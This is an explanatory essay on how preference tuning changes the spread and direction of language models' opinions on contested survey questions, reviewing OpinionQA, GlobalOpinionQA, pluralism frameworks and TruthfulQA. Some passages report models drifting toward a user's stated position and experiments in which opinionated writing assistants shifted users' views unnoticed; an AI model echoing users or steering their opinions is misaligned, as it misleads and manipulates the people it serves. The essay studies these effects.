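# Does preference tuning distort the opinions of pretrained language models, and is the distortion desirable?

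## Pretrained models, preference tuning and opinion distributions

Developers usually train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two rounds. They first train a model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. They then train it to behave as an assistant, largely using people's judgements of which answers are better. On questions that have no agreed answer, the second round often makes replies less varied and may change which views they favour. Researchers disagree about how big this change is, what causes it, and whether it is a fault.

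In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "How would you describe your household's financial situation?" and compared the replies with a 2019 survey on economic matters by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. A pretrained model, which has had only the first round of training, completed an interview transcript that included the question and broke off where the participant's reply should start. The tuned version of the same model received the question with instructions to answer as a survey participant and to reflect the full range of American opinion. The researchers drew 100 replies per question from each version and had another language model sort them into the survey's four answer categories.

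Averaged over 59 questions, about 24% of the replies from the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, would have to change category to match the American public's answers, compared with about 45% for the tuned version. The tuned replies were also much more alike in wording, even though the researchers increased the sampling randomness to encourage variety. But when they asked each version to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, the tuned version's estimates were slightly closer to the survey results (an average error of 21% against 24%, across the public and six demographic groups). Which version looks better can therefore depend on how researchers elicit a model's opinions.

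### From predicting text to preferring answers

Pretraining uses text cut into tokens, which are words and word fragments. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Pretraining tends to reproduce the frequencies of answers in the training text. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that if many internet users have answered the same question, a model predicts their text best by giving each answer about as often as they did. They treat this as an approximation. Repeated passes over the same text and cues in the surrounding text about which answer is coming both disturb it.

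A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, as a web page might, instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by continuing next-token training on prompts paired with answers that developers want the model to imitate. The model now learns from the frequencies in the developers' examples. If every example on abortion is a careful summary of the debate, the model will learn to produce careful summaries.

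Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to suggest a drink. One answer proposes coffee, the other tea, and a human labeller marks the better one. Developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score. The gap between two answers' scores represents how likely people are to prefer one to the other.

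In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. This matters for minority views because, without the penalty, the optimal model would always suggest coffee even if people preferred it by only 51 to 49.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities the starting model gave them (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). DPO normally uses a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF keeps generating new answers to score.

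Developers now use several of these methods in sequence, and "post-training" refers to the whole sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines the pipeline for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with DPO on some 200,000 to 260,000 pairs of answers, and ends with reinforcement learning using rewards that software can verify. The reinforcement learning stage has no penalty for drifting from the starting point.

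Many studies compare a pretrained model with the finished product, so they cannot show which stage of training made the difference. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated the stages for the earlier OLMo 2 in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told the model to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as a fair coin, and measured how far its choices strayed from the target on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.24 for the pretrained model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after the final stage. Roughly two fifths of the rise therefore came before any preference tuning. The task did not involve opinions, and the split between stages may be different for survey answers, but it would be a mistake to attribute every difference between a pretrained and a tuned model to preference tuning.

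### Opinion distributions and the distances between them

An opinion distribution is the set of probabilities a model gives to the possible answers to a question with no agreed correct answer. For a population, it is the share of people who choose each answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) showed the model a multiple-choice question, looked up the probability of each option's letter as the next token, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, leaving out the option to refuse. Researchers can instead sample many replies and count how often each answer appears, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did, or ask the model to write out the percentages, which gives a verbalized distribution.

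Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is and is calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely, which gives 2 bits for four options. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, uses normalized entropy (entropy divided by its maximum) to grade questions by how much people disagree on them.

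The 24% and 45% figures above use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities for each option. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Jensen-Shannon distance compares each of two distributions with their average. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. On a set of international survey questions, Sorensen and colleagues report a distance of 0.36 between American respondents and pretrained Gemma 7B, a Google model, and 0.52 between American respondents and the tuned version. Both distances are larger than the 0.26 they report between American and Japanese respondents.

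Both of these distances ignore the order of the options, which is a defect on a scale running from "a great deal" through "a fair amount" and "not much" to "not at all". Suppose everybody answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but total variation gives both models the maximum distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which places the options at positions 1 to 4 and measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The first model is then at a distance of 1 and the second at a distance of 3.

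They convert the distance into an alignment score:

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. A model's representativeness is its average score over many questions, measured against a specified population.

For ordered options, W can be computed by adding up the gaps between the running totals of the two distributions. If people split 30/40/20/10 over the four options, the running totals before the last option are 30, 70 and 90. A model that splits its probability evenly has totals of 25, 50 and 75. The gaps are 5, 20 and 15 percentage points, so W is 0.40, and dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives a score of about 0.87. A model that puts 99% on the second option and 1% on the third has totals of 0, 99 and 100. Its gaps are 30, 29 and 10 points, so W is 0.69 and the score is 0.77.

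The table sets out these cases together with one more, in which the human distribution runs backwards.

| Distribution | Entropy (bits) | Total variation from people | Jensen-Shannon distance from people | Wasserstein distance from people | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: 30/40/20/10 | 1.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform: 25/25/25/25 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Concentrated: 0/99/1/0 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
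| Reversed: 10/20/40/30 | 1.85 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The uniform model, which splits its answers evenly, does best here although it contains no information about people. A high score for a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence of human-like opinions until someone has compared it with an even split. For example, the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B was 0.24 from the American public by total variation, almost the same as the 0.25 for an even split. By Wasserstein distance it did clearly better than an even split, at 0.40 against 0.55, because its wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones. The tuned version did worse than the even split, at 0.65.

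### Narrowing and shift

Preference tuning can change a model's opinion distribution in two ways. Narrowing concentrates probability on fewer answers, whichever they are. Shift changes which answers the model favours, whether or not the spread changes. A single measure of distance between the distributions before and after tuning doesn't separate the two effects.

In the table, the concentrated model puts almost all its probability on the public's most common answer. The reversed model has lost no spread but leans the opposite way from the public. The concentrated model is farther from the public by total variation but closer by Wasserstein distance. A finding that tuning moved a model away from the public could describe either case, so it helps to report entropy alongside any distance.

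Both changes can happen at once. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computed exact answer probabilities for models choosing among 30 whole numbers. One pretrained model favoured 17, with a probability of 0.178, but its tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less than an even share (1/30) before tuning and 0.9996 after. In both cases, tuning concentrated probability on a number that the pretrained model had not favoured. Survey data would be needed to tell whether opinions on abortion or taxes change in the same way.

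### Distorted from what

Calling a distribution distorted implies a comparison with another distribution or standard. Writers on this subject use several, and they don't always say which one they mean.

The pretrained model is the most convenient baseline, since anyone with both versions can run the same questions through each. This comparison can show that the model's opinions changed, but not that the original ones were correct or even neutral. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used political and religious questions on which the majorities of two groups take opposite sides, and found that the pretrained model already leaned to one side.

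Some arguments are about whether a model expresses each opinion as often as it appears in the training text. Few people can check this directly, because they would have to count opinions across trillions of tokens. In practice, people use the pretrained model as a proxy for the text, relying on the argument about next-token prediction. The text is also a poor measure of how many people hold each opinion, because someone who posts every day contributes far more to it than someone who never writes online.

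A third possible standard is the opinions of a human population, which surveys can measure if the researcher specifies the population. No model can match everyone by default. Santurkar and colleagues note, for example, that a model can't agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

Measurement cannot settle how an assistant ought to answer a contested question. Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds of pluralism one might want from a model. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer about as often as a stated population does. Under Overton pluralism, it presents the range of reasonable answers within one response. Under steerable pluralism, it can faithfully take a stated perspective when asked. A researcher simulating a survey needs distributional pluralism, but a person asking for advice probably does not want the opinion of a randomly drawn respondent,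 even if the model matches the population accurately. Santurkar and colleagues similarly warn that a close match to some groups on their own score could mean matching racist views.

The same model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a pretrained model splits its answers 25/25/25/25 on the question in the table, and tuning moves the split to 30/40/20/10. Tuning has distorted the pretrained model's opinions but brought them closer to the public's. Drawing one answer from that distribution may still be the wrong behaviour for an assistant, which could describe the disagreement instead. Whether tuning distorts opinions is a factual question once the comparison is fixed, but whether the outcome is desirable depends on what the model is for.

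These comparisons have led to four positions. Critics of preference tuning say it removes opinions that people hold and makes models less representative than their pretrained versions. Others reply that imitating the training data would be worse because models would repeat harmful views as often as they occur there, a drawback that Sorensen and colleagues concede. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) argues that tuned models express disagreement within single answers instead of across many. For example, tuned Llama 2, a Meta model, often replied "both" where the pretrained version mostly chose yes or no. Others attribute much of the difference to the test. They can cite *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), which found that models' answers to a US census survey, after a correction for the order of the options, were closer to an even split than to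 the answers of any human population in the comparison.

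## The case that preference tuning loses opinions people hold

Developers tune models on human judgements to make them behave more as people want, but critics point out that tuned models' answers to survey questions often match the public's less closely than the pretrained models' answers did. An opinion that a quarter of the public holds may almost never appear in a tuned model's answers. A few models also serve a very large number of users, and critics argue that if all those users keep getting the same opinion, the missing opinions could become rarer among people too.

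Surveys can test the first half of this argument. The second half needs experiments on people who use the models.

### OpinionQA

The original evidence comes from OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues built from 15 Pew polls of Americans. The questions cover subjects from guns and abortion to personal finance. Pew also recorded respondents' demographic details, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of the American public as a whole and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

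The researchers tested nine models from two companies, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were pretrained models, including OpenAI's davinci, the largest version of GPT-3. The other five had further training that the researchers describe as based on human feedback. They scored how closely each model's next-token probabilities matched the survey answers, with 1 for a perfect match.

The table gives the scores for some of the groups. The first four models are OpenAI's and the last two are AI21's.

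| Group | davinci (pretrained) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | j1-grande (pretrained) | j1-grande-v2-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
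| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 | 0.788 | 0.789 |

Closeness to moderates fell from 0.792 for davinci to 0.705 for text-davinci-003, the most recent OpenAI model in the study. On a question with four ordered options, that would mean the average distance from moderates' answers rose from about 0.62 of a step along the scale to about 0.89. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. Most of the models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

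The groups that matched best also changed. Davinci was closest to moderates and to people with low incomes and little schooling. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals, postgraduates and people with high incomes, who resemble the workers OpenAI reported hiring to train an earlier model. Even so, its scores were lower than davinci's for every group in the researchers' tables. The score for liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, and the score for conservatives fell by more.

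Much of this probably comes from narrowing. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people disagree even within one party. To check whether the model was giving some group's most common answer, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers until nearly all the weight fell on the most common one, then compared the model with the result. Text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%, which the researchers call a caricature of his supporters.

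Suppose 60% of Democrats support a policy and the model picks "support" 99% of the time. Comparing only the most common answers would show a match, even though the model almost never gives the opinion of the other 40%.

The tuned model represented conservatives and liberals less well than the base model did, even when the prompt named the group. On 500 contentious questions, the researchers tried three ways of steering each model towards a group: giving the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, adding a short biography, and telling the model to pretend to be a member. They kept whichever worked best for each question. With steering, the base model, davinci, scored 0.845 with conservatives and 0.828 with liberals, while the tuned model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.748 and 0.773.

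### Which kind of tuning lowered the scores

Other results in the same study make it harder to blame preference tuning. According to its appendix, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had only supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. Yet text-davinci-001 scored just 0.716 with moderates, so most of the gap between davinci and text-davinci-003 was already present in a model that had never been trained on preferences.

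The four OpenAI models aren't successive stages of one model, though. Text-davinci-002 started from a different pretrained model, code-davinci-002, which was not in the study, and scored higher than text-davinci-001. The appendix describes text-davinci-003 only as an improved version of text-davinci-002, while the main text says it was trained with RLHF. If RLHF was the main change between the two, the fall from 0.763 to 0.705 is the best estimate here of preference tuning's effect. OpenAI did not disclose enough about the models to confirm that RLHF was the main change.

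AI21's tuned model differed little from j1-grande. It scored 0.804 with moderates, against 0.810 for j1-grande, and was still closest to the same sorts of people. Its score with conservatives fell from 0.800 to 0.780 while its score with liberals stayed about the same, so it may have shifted slightly in the same direction as OpenAI's. When steered, it scored slightly higher than j1-grande with conservatives, moderates and liberals.

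This is a useful but limited counterexample to the claim that tuning always makes a model less representative. AI21's model was "instruct tuned", which need not involve preference comparisons. Santurkar and colleagues also caution that j1-grande may itself have had some instruction tuning, in which case both models in the comparison were tuned.

Tuning made OpenAI's larger models more like people in how often they refused to answer. Survey respondents refused about 1.5% of the time. Davinci gave the refusal option 13.7% of its probability, and the three tuned davinci models gave it between 1.8% and 3.8%. The alignment score leaves out refusals, so the table doesn't show this improvement.

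The pretrained models' scores may also partly reflect evenly spread answers. The best match with moderates, at 0.822, came from ada, a pretrained model with a five-hundredth of davinci's parameters. Such a small model seems unlikely to have learned more about American opinion than davinci had. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with the answer options shuffled, the OpenAI tuned models still scored well below the pretrained ones.

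OpinionQA therefore gives good evidence that several of OpenAI's tuned models represented Americans' opinions worse than davinci did on multiple-choice questions, but weaker evidence that preference tuning was the reason. Santurkar and colleagues also leave open whether the same pattern would appear in ordinary conversation.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Americans are a small part of the world's population, and a model might represent people in other countries much worse. To test this, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic assembled GlobalOpinionQA for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a research project on beliefs across many countries. They put the questions to an Anthropic model that had been through RLHF and Constitutional AI,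 a method that trains a model to follow written principles.

By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, it was also far more certain than people were. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41.2% of people in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose it. Even in the United States, one of the countries the model matched best, a large minority held an opinion that the model would hardly ever express.

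The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers moved closer to that country's, but sometimes because it went from heavily favoring one answer to heavily favoring another. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model originally chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time, compared with about 31% of both Americans and Russians. Asked to answer as a Russian, it chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen "morally acceptable". Its written answer cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak the language.

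Critics of tuning often cite this work, but it does not compare a model before and after tuning. Its main results all come from one tuned model, so they can show that its answers were narrow and closer to those of some countries than others, but not how they got that way. Durmus and colleagues do remark, citing earlier research, that RLHF models tend to spread their probability less evenly than pretrained ones.

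However, when they varied the amount of RLHF, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This weakens the idea that more preference tuning steadily pulls a model towards particular countries. It is less informative about narrowing, because a model can become more certain of its answers without changing which country it resembles most.

### Three kinds of pluralism

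Both datasets measure distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two other kinds, Overton and steerable pluralism, and also work out what these would require of a model.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Overton pluralism depends on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Developers may add further restrictions, such as for safety. If a question has a verifiable answer, a model that presented two sides would create a false balance.

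Steerable pluralism can lead to stereotyping when the user asks for the perspective of a whole population. The model that answered as a Russian in GlobalOpinionQA followed its instructions in a sense, but it misrepresented the many Russians who disagreed with its answers.

A single model may not be able to satisfy all three kinds of pluralism. Suppose 30% of a country's adults think 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote. A model that always answers that question with a balanced summary can't also say yes 30% of the time. So a drop in distributional pluralism doesn't show that a model has become less pluralistic in every sense. Sorensen and colleagues say preference tuning might even encourage Overton pluralism, to the extent that users like balanced summaries, but they note that people also tend to prefer answers that sound assertive.

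They hypothesize only that current alignment techniques *can* reduce distributional pluralism with respect to internet users, because these techniques, unlike next-token prediction, don't reward a model for matching how often each answer occurs. They add that RLHF trains toward an average preference and treats the variation between people as noise.

### Testing models before and after tuning

Sorensen and colleagues tested the hypothesis on pairs of models, which GlobalOpinionQA's creators had not done. They used 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions that both Americans and Japanese people had answered, and a 120-item personality questionnaire with about 600,000 responses worldwide. Each prompt included a few worked examples so that the pretrained models would answer with a letter. The researchers asked each question with five prompts, varying the answers in the examples, and averaged the results.

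The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance from people's answers, where lower numbers mean a closer match. The entropy column is for the GlobalOpinionQA questions, on which Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99.

| Pretrained model → tuned model | Tuning | Distance from Americans | Distance on personality items | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | Supervised | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.32 | 1.38 → 1.15 |
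| LLaMA → Tulu | Supervised | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 | 1.38 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B → its chat version | RLHF | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 1.20 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B → its chat version | RLHF | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 | 1.19 → 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B → its instruction-tuned version | Supervised and RLHF | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 | 1.40 → 0.81 |
| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5-turbo | Undisclosed | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 1.24 → 0.76 |

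In all six pairs, the tuned model was further than the pretrained model from American, Japanese and German respondents. The only exception in the whole set was on the personality items, where GPT-3.5-turbo was closer to people than davinci-002. The researchers advise caution about that result because they could not confirm that one model came from the other.

These results are more persuasive than OpinionQA on whether models change after pretraining, since they cover several families and in most pairs the finished model is known to derive from the pretrained one. But like OpinionQA, they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Alpaca and Tulu both started from LLaMA and had only supervised fine-tuning. Alpaca stayed fairly close to LLaMA, but Tulu ended up as far from Americans as tuned Gemma did. The choice of example answers seems to matter a great deal, and can change a model as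 much as a pipeline that includes RLHF.

Pretrained models mirror the public imperfectly. Measured by entropy, every pretrained model spread its answers more widely than Americans do, and after tuning, most of the models spread theirs less widely than Americans do. Tuned Gemma's entropy of 0.81 was closer to the human figure than pretrained Gemma's 1.40, but the tuned model's answers were further from people's overall.

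To find out how much of the match came from spread alone, Sorensen and colleagues shuffled the answer labels within each model's distribution. This keeps the entropy the same but changes which answers get the most probability. Shuffling increased the distance from Americans for every model, tuned or not, so each model's original distribution contained some information about which answers people prefer. With the labels shuffled, pretrained Gemma was at 0.45 and tuned Gemma at 0.61, a gap of 0.16, the same as with the labels in place. For the other pairs, the shuffled gap was at least as large as the real one.

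So on these questions, the loss of spread in the tuned models' answers is roughly enough to explain why they match Americans' answers less closely. There is little sign that the models became worse at identifying the popular answers. Critics may still object, because a minority opinion that falls from 20% of replies to 1% has nearly disappeared from what users see.

The hypothesis is about internet users, but Sorensen and colleagues compared the models with national populations. Their results support the claim that tuned models represent these populations less well, but are only indirect evidence of whether tuning discards opinions found in the training data.

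### One opinion for many users

If tuning has concentrated a model's answers, two people who ask it for advice will probably get the same opinion, whereas two different friends may well have given them different ones. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, including in politics and law. An opinion built into a popular model could therefore appear in a lot of what people write and read.

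Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether an assistant's opinions influence the person using it. They asked 1,506 people to reply to a post about whether social media was good for society, on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit. One group wrote without help, a second had an assistant that argued social media was good, and a third had one that argued it was bad.

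The assistant worked like predictive text in an email program. When a participant paused for three quarters of a second, it showed a continuation in grey, which the participant could accept word by word, ignore or replace by asking for another. A hidden instruction set which side the model took. Afterwards, participants answered a survey that included whether social media was good for society. The researchers delayed this question after the writing task so that participants would be less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Another 500 people judged the opinions in each sentence of the posts, and they agreed 84.1% of the time when more than one person rated the same sentence.

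In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reports that people who wrote with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say in the survey that they held that opinion. These effects are hard to attribute to the mere presence of an assistant, because the two assistants were biased in opposite directions.

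The experiment is good evidence that an assistant with a strong opinion can change what its users write and what they say they think. It is less clear whether ordinary tuned models have this effect. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong and chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views. They created the bias by giving instructions to text-davinci-002, one of the models in OpinionQA, not by tuning it.

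When a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model started to follow the participant's opinion. The researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to keep the assistant on its assigned side. This matters for the critics' argument because, without that instruction, the assistant might have helped people with firm opinions express them, whatever they were.

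Later experiments extended the finding to more divisive subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and they mostly did not notice the bias or the change in their own opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on both projects, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference, although telling users about the bias is a common response to worries about biased models.

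In both projects, the researchers supplied the bias themselves, so critics still need evidence that models in normal use lean in a consistent direction. *IssueBench* (2025) offers some. It took 3,916 templates for writing requests from real conversations between users and models, and combined them with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, to make about 2.49 million prompts. The models tested had very similar biases on the vast majority of issues, so a user who switched to a competitor's model would often find the same slant.

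Tuning may not be the reason for that similarity. The pretrained models in OpinionQA also tended to match the same groups best, even though they came from two companies. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that training on similar snapshots of the internet may explain this. Going back to pretrained models might give users a wider range of opinions from each model, but the models might still share much the same biases.

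Narrow suggestions may also make people's writing more alike, even when nobody intends to persuade them. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity between people's argumentative essays depended on how diverse the assistant's suggestions were. It also describes research in which Indian authors who wrote with an AI system gave more generic or exoticised descriptions of Indian festivals and food. These findings are closer to the critics' concern than the persuasion experiments are, because the harm is a loss of variety, which can happen without the model taking a side.

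None of this means developers should make every model match a survey. Santurkar and colleagues present their scores as probes for spotting when a model misrepresents a group, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They add that an easily steered model could deepen polarisation by telling each user what they already believe. Durmus and colleagues likewise make no claim about how closely a model should represent each country.

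Sorensen and colleagues go further and argue that developers should often increase pluralism. But they would not want the randomness of distributional pluralism in customer support, where a company needs to control what the model says. They also ask researchers to specify which population a model is meant to represent, but leave open which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should represent.

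## The case that imitating the training data would be worse

Defenders of tuning argue that a pretrained model's spread of opinion is the wrong standard for an assistant, so losing some of it isn't necessarily a fault. The spread depends on who wrote the training text and on how the user words the question, and it includes common errors and hateful views roughly as often as people write them down. This argument is compatible with the critics' survey results, because a tuned model could match the public less well than its pretrained version and still be the better assistant.

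### Who writes the training text

Pew surveys a carefully chosen pool of people and, as Santurkar and colleagues explain, supplies weights to correct for sampling bias. Web text is not sampled or weighted this way, and frequent writers count for more in it.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 want a new bypass and 400 don't. One in ten on each side posts about it online, but the opponents are angrier and write ten posts each, while the supporters write five. That makes 400 posts against the bypass and 300 for it. A model that reproduced these frequencies perfectly would oppose the bypass 57% of the time, although 60% of the town wants it.

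Survey comparisons give this argument only modest support. Santurkar and colleagues found that all their models, pretrained and tuned, represented some groups poorly, including Mormons, widowed people and people aged 65 or over. Some of these groups may write relatively little online. But pretrained davinci matched very conservative Americans (0.772) about as well as very liberal ones (0.768). It also matched people with little schooling more closely than people with more, which would be surprising if highly educated writers dominated its answers. If the scores mostly reflect answers spread evenly across the options, though, they are weak evidence about the training text either way.

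Critics can accept all this and ask for a better target than web text. Web text is unrepresentative, which is a reason not to preserve the pretrained distribution, but that is no objection to a model that deliberately matches a survey. Sorensen and colleagues suggest two ways of bringing a model closer to a chosen population: pretraining on more text from it, or training on its survey answers. They don't know how well the second would generalize to new questions, and for many open-ended questions nobody has counted how often people give each answer.

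### The wording picks the voice

A pretrained model has no single set of opinions to preserve. A question worded like a post on a gun owners' forum tends to get the sort of reply found there, and the same question worded like an exam question may get a different one.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested how much the prompt changes a pretrained model's answers by asking the largest GPT-3 the same 817 questions under several prompts. With a prompt of ordinary trivia questions and answers, 20.4% of the model's answers were true. A prompt that encouraged truthful answers raised this to 58.1%, and one that encouraged the opposite lowered it to 12.5%. The questions were about facts, but there is no obvious reason to expect opinions to vary less with the prompt.

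This would mean that an assistant often repeated users' assumptions back to them. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of four sizes to name a fact that the government is lying about. The question presupposes that the government is lying, and the models answered accordingly. One answer was the economy, another was the safety of vaccines, and the largest model's was the existence of extraterrestrial life.

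Tuning does not reliably stop a model from drifting towards the user's side. In the co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, a tuned model shifted towards the participant's position whenever the participant argued strongly.

A developer could also set an untuned model's voice with a fixed prompt, but writing the prompt means choosing which voice the model continues, much as tuning does. An early Anthropic model falls somewhere between prompting and tuning. Anthropic wrote a prompt to encourage "helpful, honest, and harmless" answers, then trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there.

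### Common falsehoods

Next-token training rewards a model for reproducing common mistakes as well as common opinions. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely given the training text. They expected larger models to produce more of these, because a model that predicts human writing better will also predict human misconceptions better.

To test this, they wrote questions that some people answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and politics. They tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot, and its answer to who really caused 9/11 was the US government.

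The best result was 58%, from GPT-3 with the encouraging prompt, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. With the trivia prompt, the smallest GPT-3 gave true answers 37% of the time and the largest 20.4%. The GPT-Neo/J models, a family of open models from another developer, also gave fewer true answers as they got larger, even though the researchers had not selected questions to make them fail.

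The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. Larger models did better on these versions, so the form of the questions probably doesn't explain the failures.

The scoring makes the decline look steeper than it was. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" counted as true, and small models gave more answers that were true but uninformative. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% for the smallest GPT-3 to 18.2% for the largest. However, larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where a model could not avoid the question.

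The encouraging prompt also helped less than it first appears, because most of the gain in truthfulness came from answers that contained no information. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

*TruthfulQA* is now mainly of historical interest. It was designed to elicit false answers from GPT-3, and neither the scores nor the trend with size describes current assistants. By early 2022, four newer models had already scored better, and accuracy among the largest models was rising with size again. One was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human preferences. Another was the Anthropic model with the trained-in prompt. Without that training, its accuracy still fell as size increased.

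These results support the claim that further training can correct errors learned by imitation. But preference tuning was not the only remedy. WebGPT could search the web, and Gopher's developers had filtered its pretraining data more heavily for high-quality text. All four models still scored well below humans.

### Harmful views in proportion

If 2% of the replies in the training text to a question about an ethnic minority are abusive, a model that matched those proportions would give 20,000 abusive answers per million. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting this problem by first defining a range of reasonable answers. Someone must then decide what is reasonable, which they admit is hard to do without being arbitrary.

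The harm argument justifies removing some answers, but it doesn't justify shifting probability toward one of the answers that remain. If 58% of replies give one answer, 40% give another and 2% are abuse, removing the abuse leaves a split of about 59 to 41. Text-davinci-003 was far more lopsided than that, putting nearly all its probability on a single answer to most OpinionQA questions. On subjects such as personal finance, the less popular answers harm nobody.

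### A million users ask the same question

Suppose a country is split 60 to 40 against compulsory voting. A million of its people, split the same way, ask an assistant whether voting should be compulsory. The assistant could pick each user's answer at random, with a 60% chance of opposing compulsory voting. It could also always give the majority view, present both sides, or decline to answer.

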